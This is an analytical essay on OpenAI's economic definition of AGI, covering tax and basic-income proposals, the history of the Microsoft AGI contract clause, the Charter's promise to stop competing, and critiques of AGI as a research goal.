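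Drago also points out that oil runs out and has to compete with other sources of energy, so oil states have a reason to develop their people's skills as an alternative, while a country with AGI would have no such reason. He suggests that the curse has begun when a rich country's revenue starts to look like an oil state's, with much less from income taxes and much more from companies. By that test it hasn't begun in the United States, where corporate tax fell from 8.9% of federal receipts in the first ten months of fiscal 2025 to 6.5% in the same months of fiscal 2026.

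### What OpenAI's leaders predicted

Sam Altman predicted in March 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, that software would do more and more of the work people do, and that power would shift further from labour to capital. In the essay, excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Moore’s Law for Everything*, he warned that most people would end up worse off unless policy adapted. He proposed taxing companies and land, the two assets he expected to hold most of the value.

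Under Altman's proposal, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An "American Equity Fund" would distribute the proceeds, which he estimated at $13,500 a year for every adult within a decade. For 250 million adults, that is about $3.4 trillion a year, or nearly two-thirds of federal revenue in 2025. Raising that much at a rate of 2.5% would require companies and land worth $135 trillion. The company tax would also gradually change who owns American business, leaving a company's original shareholders with about 78% of it after ten years (0.975^10).

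Altman discussed the plan with the tax expert William Gale in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. The host remarked that even the vocabulary was a problem, because "AGI" means adjusted gross income to people who work on American taxes.

OpenAI argued for a gradual transition in 2023, but said that even a slow start would probably lead to rapid change in the final stages. It thought AI developers might have to slow down together at critical moments to give society time to adapt. Altman sounded much calmer at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, where he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He thought life would mostly go on as before, with a faster economy, and that the bigger changes would come later, on the way to superintelligence.

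These statements are compatible if AGI's effects come years after AGI itself, as slow adoption would imply. But a government that believed the 2021 essay would start rewriting its tax code now, while one that believed the 2024 remark could reasonably wait. Altman's remark can be tested only once AGI has arrived. If it arrived in September 2026, as Greg Brockman believes, the remark has been right so far.

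In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject of taxes in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which Angelo (2026) describes as a plan to shift taxes from labour to capital, partly through higher taxes on corporate income. The paper also proposed a national wealth fund. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies would provide some of the fund's money and that citizens would receive its returns directly. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could help coordinate a slowdown in AI development. In the same paper, *Built for broad benefit*, they said they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which would spread the tools but would not guarantee anyone an income from them.

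### Taxes, shares and basic income

Most proposals for replacing wage taxes and wages combine a way to raise money with a way to pay it out.

| Proposal | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Owners pay more on profits, dividends and gains | Reduces investment in everything, including houses and factories |
| Compute tax | Owners of AI chips pay for having or using them | Companies can build data centres abroad |
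| Token tax | AI companies or users pay for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes | Makes useful work dearer, and better models may need fewer tokens |
| Public shares | Companies give shares to a fund that citizens own | The state profits from companies it regulates |
| Basic income | Every adult gets the same cash payment | Needs a large source of money, and a later government can cut it |

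ITIF objects that taxing tokens, computing power or automation makes productive technology more expensive to adopt. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, partly agree. They would tax AI services that people consume, such as an AI companion, but not AI that firms use to produce other things. Taxing AI used in production would discourage a manufacturer from using it to design a cheaper heat pump, and buyers would then pay more for the heat pump.

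Taxing consumption could stop working if AI systems eventually absorbed most of the economy's resources themselves. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AGI at that stage to harvesting. Suppose the AI sector owns $100 billion of assets that grow by 20% a year before tax. A 15% annual tax on those assets would raise $15 billion at first, and a 5% tax would raise $5 billion. But the sector would grow by 15% a year under the lower tax and only 5% under the higher one. After twenty years, the lower tax would raise about $82 billion a year and the higher one about $40 billion. The best rate therefore depends on how much people today care about the future.

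*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests the objection that a national tax would drive AI offshore. In its model, a tax based on server location loses revenue when the servers move, but a British tax on the value of AI services used in Britain does not. The simulation gives more support to the objection that taxes shrink their own base, because revenue falls further below a simple projection as the tax rate rises.

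How governments spend the money matters as much as how they raise it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a capital tax reduces inequality in the short run if it pays for a basic income. The reduction is smaller if the money subsidises wages, since people without jobs get nothing, and inequality rises if the money subsidises AI. The survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes proposals for equity taxes, which would give the public part-ownership of AI companies. The shares would rise in value with the companies, so the public's income would not depend on legislators raising a payment every year.

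OpenAI's 2023 statement mentions sponsoring a large basic income study, whose results appeared in 2024. Researchers gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That reduction matters less if machines do most of the work. The study couldn't show what happens when nearly everybody depends on the payment.

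Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them. Alaska is a mild example. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away, though property rights also depend on the state.

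Competition between countries is another problem. Drago argues that a state which taxes AI to fund a basic income could fall behind one that spends everything on better AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard taxes on AI mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful. They want developers to build tools that augment workers, give ordinary people control over AI, and make the world safer from AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise control. The first of these proposals is the weak point, because an employer choosing between an assistant for a bookkeeper and a replacement will usually buy whichever is cheaper, and on the Charter definition the replacement is also better.

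### Is AI outrunning the law?

Events in 2026 give some support to the claim that law moves too slowly. In July, the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, including those employers use to hire and manage workers. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Transformer reports that three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were still before the US Congress in early December. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, METR's time horizon for public models grew more than twentyfold in the 20 months to November 2026.

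But lawmakers chose some of these delays, and they moved quickly when they agreed on a narrow problem. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that create fake nude images of people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced the start of that ban, about four months after the amendment took effect.

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Their concerns were mainly electricity bills, water and pollution, so the results are weak evidence of how they would vote on work or taxes. But the results do show that people can still obstruct the AI industry through local votes, which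 is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are already losing their influence.

None of these measures would replace taxes on wages, extend pensions to people who never worked, or restore a union's leverage. AI hasn't yet forced lawmakers to make such changes, since receipts from income and payroll taxes are still rising. An obvious emergency may be a better test of how fast governments can act. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States, Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most adults. It could do the same if millions of people lost their jobs to AI in one year. But the government borrowed heavily to pay for its pandemic response, and its deficit that year reached 14.7% of GDP. It couldn't borrow on that scale every year to replace lost wages. It would need a permanent source of money, and the owners of that source would have strong reason to oppose a law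 that drew on it.

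## What happened when contracts and company rules relied on the definition?

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft included terms, known as the AGI clause, that would change each side's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote the clause at least twice before dropping it. OpenAI also made a promise in its Charter that depends on AGI being close.

### 2019: a licence that stopped short of AGI

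In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing but that building a product would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Fortune (2019), Greg Brockman said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Microsoft had no commercial claim to AGI itself.

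The public first saw the 36-page contract in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could have mattered in a dispute over a fleet of specialised programs that together did most paid work. The fleet would probably satisfy the Charter, but Microsoft's lawyers could have argued that no single system in it was AGI.

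Brockman's announcement of the deal gave yet another description of AGI, as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A machine could meet that description without being able to run a warehouse.

OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. According to OpenAI's website, as quoted by VentureBeat in 2023, an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Under that wording, Microsoft could have kept selling older models. Other accounts describe a harsher clause. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void".

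### 2023: the $100 billion test

The companies signed a new agreement in 2023 but didn't publish it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, that the agreement contained a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to wording much like the Charter's, so a system apparently had to satisfy both.

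Evidence from the Musk trial complicates the $100 billion figure. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirms this. Repaying every investor in full would have taken $275 billion, so the reported $100 billion test was probably based mostly on Microsoft's return.

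Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. If the test rose with the targets, its threshold would have risen from $100 billion to about $207 billion after four increases, and OpenAI would have needed systems about twice as profitable to reach the same legal milestone.

Accounts also conflict over what Microsoft stood to lose under the 2023 terms. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, and Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI. But Field writes in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies' announcement that month supports Field, because it lists rights to models developed after AGI among the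 changes. Perhaps the 2023 agreement treated access to the technology separately from the right to sell it.

### October 2025: a panel of experts

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and the two renegotiated the AGI clause at the same time. Under the new terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and some rights would depend on the panel's verdict (OpenAI, 2025).

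Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The licence would be exclusive only until AGI, as would Microsoft's right to host the interface that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts that share at roughly 20%.

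Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power. The announcement made no provision for anyone else building AGI first, so if Google had done so, OpenAI would still have owed Microsoft a share of its revenue.

The companies didn't publish the panel's members or criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out. They also didn't say whether the $100 billion test still applied. Keeping it would have been odd, because the $100 billion was the total of the caps on investors' profits, and the restructuring had replaced those capped profits with ordinary shares.

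The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft had both already criticized the idea of AGI they were relying on. In February 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that claiming an AGI milestone was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

### 2026: the clause disappears

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same, but they still didn't publish the definition.

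The Amazon deal may also contain an AGI condition. Amazon has to invest $35 billion of its investment total if OpenAI goes public or reaches a milestone that is redacted in the public filings, and GeekWire reports speculation that the milestone is AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That statement is consistent with a payment that starts at AGI, although GeekWire takes it as a sign that the speculation is wrong.

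Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the change was prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

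The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and Field inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms.

| Terms from | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's wording, for a single system | OpenAI's board | Any right to sell the AGI system, and perhaps older technology too |
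| 2023 | Similar wording, plus the ability to make about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, according to its website | Accounts conflict |
| October 2025 | An unpublished definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research methods and its share of revenue |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

### Why the Charter's wording made a bad trigger

The Charter definition leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and how well and how independently a system must do it. These gaps do little harm in a mission statement, but the parties to a contract can dispute each one, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in whether AGI had been reached. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, for example, then at a 20% share it would have paid Microsoft $10 billion for every year without a decision that AGI had been reached.

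In the 2019 version, OpenAI's own non-profit board decided whether AGI had been reached. This made sense because the clause was meant to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, and the board existed to protect OpenAI's mission. But the arrangement gave Microsoft no reason to accept the board's decision. By 2023 Microsoft was investing billions and had good reason to want something firmer than the board's opinion.

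The published accounts of the 2019 terms mention no deadline, so Microsoft's rights could have ended after three years or continued indefinitely.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what one deal covered. Later bonds rely on conditions that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy an experimental drug often agree to pay more if the US regulator approves it by a certain date. The regulator makes that decision independently of the deal, but no public body decides whether something is AGI.

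It was also unclear what it meant to "declare" AGI. Reuters reports that Altman said in a late 2025 podcast that "we built AGI", but that it hadn't changed the world much. The February statement still described the revenue share as unchanged, so his remark evidently didn't count as a declaration.

The Musk trial gave little guidance on how a court would read the definition. AGI was central to Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. But The Information reports that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

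### What the profit test fixed, and what it broke

A figure in dollars is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", because accountants already measure profit. The amount also made sense, because it meant that Microsoft wouldn't lose its rights before OpenAI's systems could earn at least what Microsoft had been promised.

Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A chatbot that helps with homework and recipes could have 400 million subscribers, each bringing in $60 of profit a year. It would earn $24 billion a year and reach $100 billion in a little over four years. On The Decoder's account, such a chatbot would still fail the other half of the definition, which brings back the arguments about "most" work that the profit figure was supposed to avoid.

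Competition could make a far better system fail the profit test. Suppose OpenAI's systems can do 20 million people's jobs, and the computing for each job costs $1,000 a year. With no rivals, OpenAI charges $10,000 a year per job, makes a profit of $180 billion a year and passes within seven months. If another lab sells equally good systems, the price might fall to $1,100. OpenAI then makes a profit of $2 billion a year and needs fifty years to pass with the same systems. If it gave the systems away, it would never pass, although that would arguably serve its mission better.

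The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, and accountants can't audit an ability. Someone would have to forecast what the systems would earn over an unknown number of years, and the two companies would have wanted different forecasts. Waiting for actual profits would have avoided this problem but delayed a decision for a long time. When The Information published its report, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

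### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

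Unlike the AGI clause, this promise takes effect before AGI exists. That is sensible, since helping a rival to be careful is of little use once the rival has finished, but it makes the trigger a forecast. The three forecasters who considered the automation of remote jobs in 2023 gave median estimates ranging from 4 to 40 years. "Better than even" requires a median of two years or less, so one informed person could think the condition had been met decades before another did.

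OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether the rival was value-aligned, careful about safety and ahead, and few companies would want to reach all three conclusions about a competitor. The promise's wording doesn't cover a close race either. If OpenAI had a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and a rival had 65%, it isn't obvious that the rival would get there "before we do".

In November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI went on releasing competing models. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because one test can't establish that Anthropic is closer to AGI, and OpenAI may not think Anthropic meets the promise's other conditions. Anyone who agrees with Brockman that OpenAI has already reached AGI could also say that no rival can now come close first. But it is hard to think of evidence that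 would oblige OpenAI to act on the promise if it didn't want to.

### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

Altman published OpenAI's new principles on 26 April 2026, the day before the company announced the end of the AGI clause. The principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. "AGI" appears only twice, once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as less about AGI and more about power. That is a fair description of the emphasis, but the mission itself hasn't changed.

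The new document doesn't include the promise to stop and assist. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

This goes further than the Charter in one respect, because OpenAI might hold back its own work even if nobody else was ahead. It covers societal problems as well as safety. But Altman says only that he expects such periods. He doesn't commit OpenAI to them or give an example of what would start one, and he doesn't mention ceasing to compete with a rival. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the document partly as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. Altman does use it to defend buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is still relatively small.

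The new principles don't formally replace the Charter. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, including the 2018 definition and the promise, and Altman's text neither mentions nor withdraws it. He says OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. By that standard, OpenAI should say so if it has dropped the promise. Otherwise, it has two sets of principles and no published rule about which applies when they differ.

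Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, have since proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Several thresholds are probably more useful than one, though somebody would have to define each of them. Rivals would also have to agree to the proposal, whereas OpenAI could keep its Charter promise alone.

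### What would a workable rule have to specify?

A government, regulator or company that wants a rule to depend on AGI has to decide much more than which definition it prefers.

1. **The test.** The rule needs a fixed list of work from a base year, a pass mark, and limits on cost and human help. It should be difficult for either side to change the result by setting prices.
2. **Who can ask for a verdict.** Under the October 2025 terms, the process started only if OpenAI declared AGI. A regulator would need the power to start it without the company's consent.
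3. **Who judges.** The judges' names, their pay and their criteria should be public before anyone knows which side the result will favour.
4. **Which systems they can examine.** A lab that wants to avoid a verdict could keep its best model for internal use, so the judges need access to unreleased models.
5. **How early the rule applies.** A licence can end when AGI arrives, but a rule meant to prevent a dangerous race has to start sooner, at a lower score.
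6. **What happens if the result is unclear.** The rule needs a default, a date for the next test and a way to appeal.

For example, a licence could end when a named testing body finds that AI systems do acceptable work on more than half of 1,000 secret projects, chosen to represent the jobs of 2025, weighted by wages. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A score of 51% therefore wouldn't reliably show that the systems could do more than half of such work, and the contract might require 55% or a second test. At the average price of projects in the Remote Labor Index, buying the human work for comparison would cost about $600,000, which is very little compared with the billions that could be in dispute, though testing physical jobs would cost far more.

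If a payment of $10 billion a year stops at a single score, both sides have a strong incentive to fight over the last percentage point. They would have much less to fight over if the payment were a share of revenue that fell gradually from 20% to zero as scores rose from 40% to 80%. At $50 billion of annual revenue, each point on the test would then change the payment by $250 million a year.

OpenAI and Microsoft chose a simpler solution and tied their terms to the end of 2030 and the end of 2032, which no panel has to confirm. But the terms will stay the same whether OpenAI's systems have taken over most paid work by then or have barely improved. Two companies can accept that risk and renegotiate if they need to. Fixed dates suit a government less well if its rule is meant to protect people when machines take over their work, because the date could come years too early or too late.

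## Is the economic definition a useful target for an AI lab?

A lab can use a target to decide what its researchers work on, to tell the public what it expects to build, or to set the point at which extra safety duties begin. The Charter definition is most useful for warning the public about jobs and least useful for deciding when those safety duties should begin.

The economic definition describes what OpenAI is trying to make, since its Charter says that it will try to build AGI itself. Its mission, however, is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the Charter says that helping others to achieve this would also fulfil the mission.

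### The case for aiming at paid work

The economic definition concerns work, which people already care about, and it gives a lab something to test, such as whether a client would accept a set of accounts prepared by an AI. It also avoids questions that no experiment can settle. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that some people who say "AGI" now mean something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

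The economic definition also holds AI work to the standard of a paying client. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Claude Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crude. A lab might accept that design if it wanted only an impressive picture, but it would have to fix the prongs to outperform jewellers.

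Progress towards the target is at least partly measurable. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on tests of paid work to be more useful.

By adopting this definition, a company also warns the public that it wants to outperform people at most of their work, and gives them a standard to hold it to. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, applied that standard when Astra came out. She told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about the model.

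### Whose work counts?

Johnson also objects to the definition, arguing that it contains a value judgement because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. In her view, the definition puts productivity ahead of care, responsibility, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning.

Weighting work by wages matters most when a lab uses the definition to choose its research. Suppose nurses in two countries write the same kind of patient notes, but those who write in English earn $90,000 a year and those who write in Bengali earn $6,000. A lab that wants its systems to cover as much of the world's wages as possible gains fifteen times as much from each nurse in the richer country, so it would perfect its systems' English before starting on Bengali.

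A score weighted by wages gives almost no weight to work that nobody could do before. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But few people had ever earned a living by working out protein shapes, so AlphaFold would barely raise the score.

The best reply to Johnson is that every list of important tasks contains a value judgement, and weighting tasks by wages at least makes that judgement visible. Anyone who thinks society underpays care workers can recalculate the score counting every hour of work equally. This is a good defence of using wages to measure effects on jobs, but a weaker defence of using them to guide research, because publishing the weights doesn't stop a lab from following them.

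Johnson also asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. OpenAI could answer that part of her objection by calling its target "labour-replacing AI". That name would probably be less popular, but nobody would mistake the target for a theory of intelligence.

### Replacing workers or helping them

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into AI that imitates people. If a machine does a worker's job, the employer no longer needs the worker, who loses both income and bargaining power. If the machine helps the worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker and has to share the gains. Concentrated wealth also tends to become political power, so people who have lost their bargaining power may be unable to change the rules that keep them poor. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap.

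His argument about human-like AI in general applies especially well to the Charter, because "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" describes a substitute for workers, whereas a machine can pass the Turing test without taking anyone's job.

Brynjolfsson also thinks that replacing workers is the less ambitious goal. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his time, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the economic value added since then came from new goods and services, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

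A list of jobs from a base year, such as 2025, works better as a test than as a goal, because a lab that aimed only at the list would be making cheaper versions of what people already had that year.

According to Brynjolfsson, researchers, managers and lawmakers all favour using machines to replace workers. Researchers know that a human ability is possible because people have it, so copying it is safer than inventing something new. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without reorganising the business. Lawmakers encourage this by taxing wages more heavily than capital.

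His tax example is less convincing than the rest. He compares two companies that each make $1 billion in profit with AI, one with a thousand employees and one with none, and says the second pays far less tax. But if each employee earns $60,000 and brings in about $14,200 in federal tax, the thousand employees add only $14 million to the $210 million in corporate tax each company would owe at the standard rate. The difference would matter more in an ordinary business with small profits and many staff.

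*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, hardly tested, and poorly supported by economic history. It blames an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automation in factories.

The distinction between automation and augmentation is indeed vague. Accounting software can automate the matching of bank statements and also augment the bookkeeper who used to do it. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that the distinction is trickier in practice than in theory. His historical evidence doesn't separate the two effects well either. He credits augmentation with much of the more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820, but machines also replaced a huge amount of labour over the same period.

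Still, a lab that wants to help workers can score the work they produce with its AI. Suppose a bookkeeper working alone produces correct accounts for 90 clients out of 100, an AI working alone manages 70, and the bookkeeper using the AI manages 98. The AI fails the Charter's standard because it does worse than the bookkeeper, but using it cuts the number of incorrect accounts by four-fifths. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show this benefit, because both compare the AI's work with a professional's.

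A lab can't control what customers do with its tools, and a firm might use a better tool to employ fewer bookkeepers. That is one reason Brynjolfsson wants governments to change the incentives. He doesn't want to slow the technology down, and he later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he presumably sees no harm in comparing machines with people as long as labs don't aim only to replace people.

A defender of the Charter could also say that society should automate the work and share the proceeds. Brynjolfsson responds by pointing to free trade. Economists promised that the winners would compensate the workers who lost out, but once the winners had become more powerful, they didn't do so. OpenAI's proposal for a national wealth fund would need stronger guarantees than that promise.

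### Would speed of learning be a better target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues object that a definition limited to economically valuable work is not general. They don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but modern chess programs beat him easily. He seems good at chess only because other people are worse. On this view, people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival, and can't see how many other tasks they would be hopeless at.

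The researchers want a target to be feasible, consistent with its name, and possible to assess. They list the Charter's wording twice, once credited to a DeepMind paper and once to OpenAI. They reject the first entry because a definition limited to valuable work isn't general, and the second because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. The second criticism is too strong, since testers can stop the set from growing by using a list of tasks from a base year, although such a list is a poor guide for research.

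Their alternative is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. A system qualifies if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't. The measure of progress is how fast it learns. Under this target, unlike the Charter definition, a lab would get full credit for something like AlphaFold.

How fast AI learns also matters for workers, perhaps more than the paper suggests. Suppose a bookkeeper loses a job to AI and spends two years training as a paralegal. If AI can learn a paralegal's work in a week, the training may be useless by the time it ends. A test that covers only the jobs AI can do today would not reveal this risk.

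But SAI also has gaps. The paper leaves open what makes a task useful and mentions economic value as one possible answer, which would bring back Johnson's objection. Comparing how fast systems learn also requires a standard of performance. One system might reach 80% of a professional's quality in a day and never improve further, while another takes a month and ends up better than the professional. Only the second would meet the definition of SAI, but finding that out requires testing how well each system does the job, which SAI was supposed to make unnecessary.

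The paper's case for specialists has also weakened. It argues that, with limited resources, a system that only folds proteins will beat one that also has to fold laundry. That may be true at the very top of a field. But general language models now write software, prepare legal documents and control simulated robots, and customers may prefer one adequate system to fifty excellent ones they have to connect themselves. The paper also claims that such models' errors multiply as their output gets longer, which makes long tasks unreliable. METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours counts against this, at least for software.

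### The six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that the research community should stop treating AGI, however defined, as its "north-star goal", the one aim that guides everything else. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. They use OpenAI's definition to illustrate only one trap, the goal lottery, but the other five also apply to it in varying degrees.

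| Trap | What goes wrong | How far it affects the Charter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | Partly: OpenAI published its wording, but "most" and "outperform" mean different things to different readers |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas lead to claims that no result could refute | Less than "smarter than humans", but only if someone fixes the list of work |
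| Presuming value-neutrality | A political or ethical choice looks technical | Strongly: wages look like neutral data |
| Goal lottery | Money or luck, not merit, decides which goal people adopt | Strongly: the goal is also a very profitable product |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Strongly: "most work" doesn't say which work should come first |
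| Normalized exclusion | The people and disciplines affected have no say | Strongly: a lab can adopt the goal without asking any of the workers |

The history of AI shows the harm a goal lottery can do. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's systems, partly because gatekeepers favoured other approaches. Meanwhile, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. If nearly everyone now pursues AGI by the same method, the field could be making a similar mistake without knowing it.

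Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and involving more people in choosing them. For example, a lab could aim to halve the errors in hospital discharge letters, or to translate medical advice into 200 languages as accurately as a professional interpreter. Anyone could check whether the lab had succeeded, and patients could say whether the goal was worth pursuing.

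They also don't think a better definition would make AGI a good goal. They think a single grand goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the word AGI now carries too much hype for any definition to fix. They accept that careful work such as *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps, and that they can't rule out further improvements.

A stronger reply is that their argument is about a research field, while OpenAI is one company. A field can have many goals even if each lab has only one, just as medicine benefits from some hospitals treating only eyes. But the largest labs control so much of the money and computing power that their goals affect everyone else's. Musser writes that AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment".

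If researchers must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is much vaguer than the Charter definition and hardly differs from OpenAI's stated mission. A lab would still need specific goals, and the paper's best advice is to have them. Paid work could supply some of them, but not all.

### What the labs now say about AGI

OpenAI's leaders no longer talk about the definition as a target. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). Windows Central quotes him as saying of AGI on a podcast late that year that "we never defined that", although OpenAI had defined it in 2018 and had signed a contract that used the definition.

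In July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). The singularity usually means the point at which AI advances too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Around the time of Astra's launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and very poorly defined, according to Information Age. Brockman described AGI more warmly as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", but this description is no easier to test.

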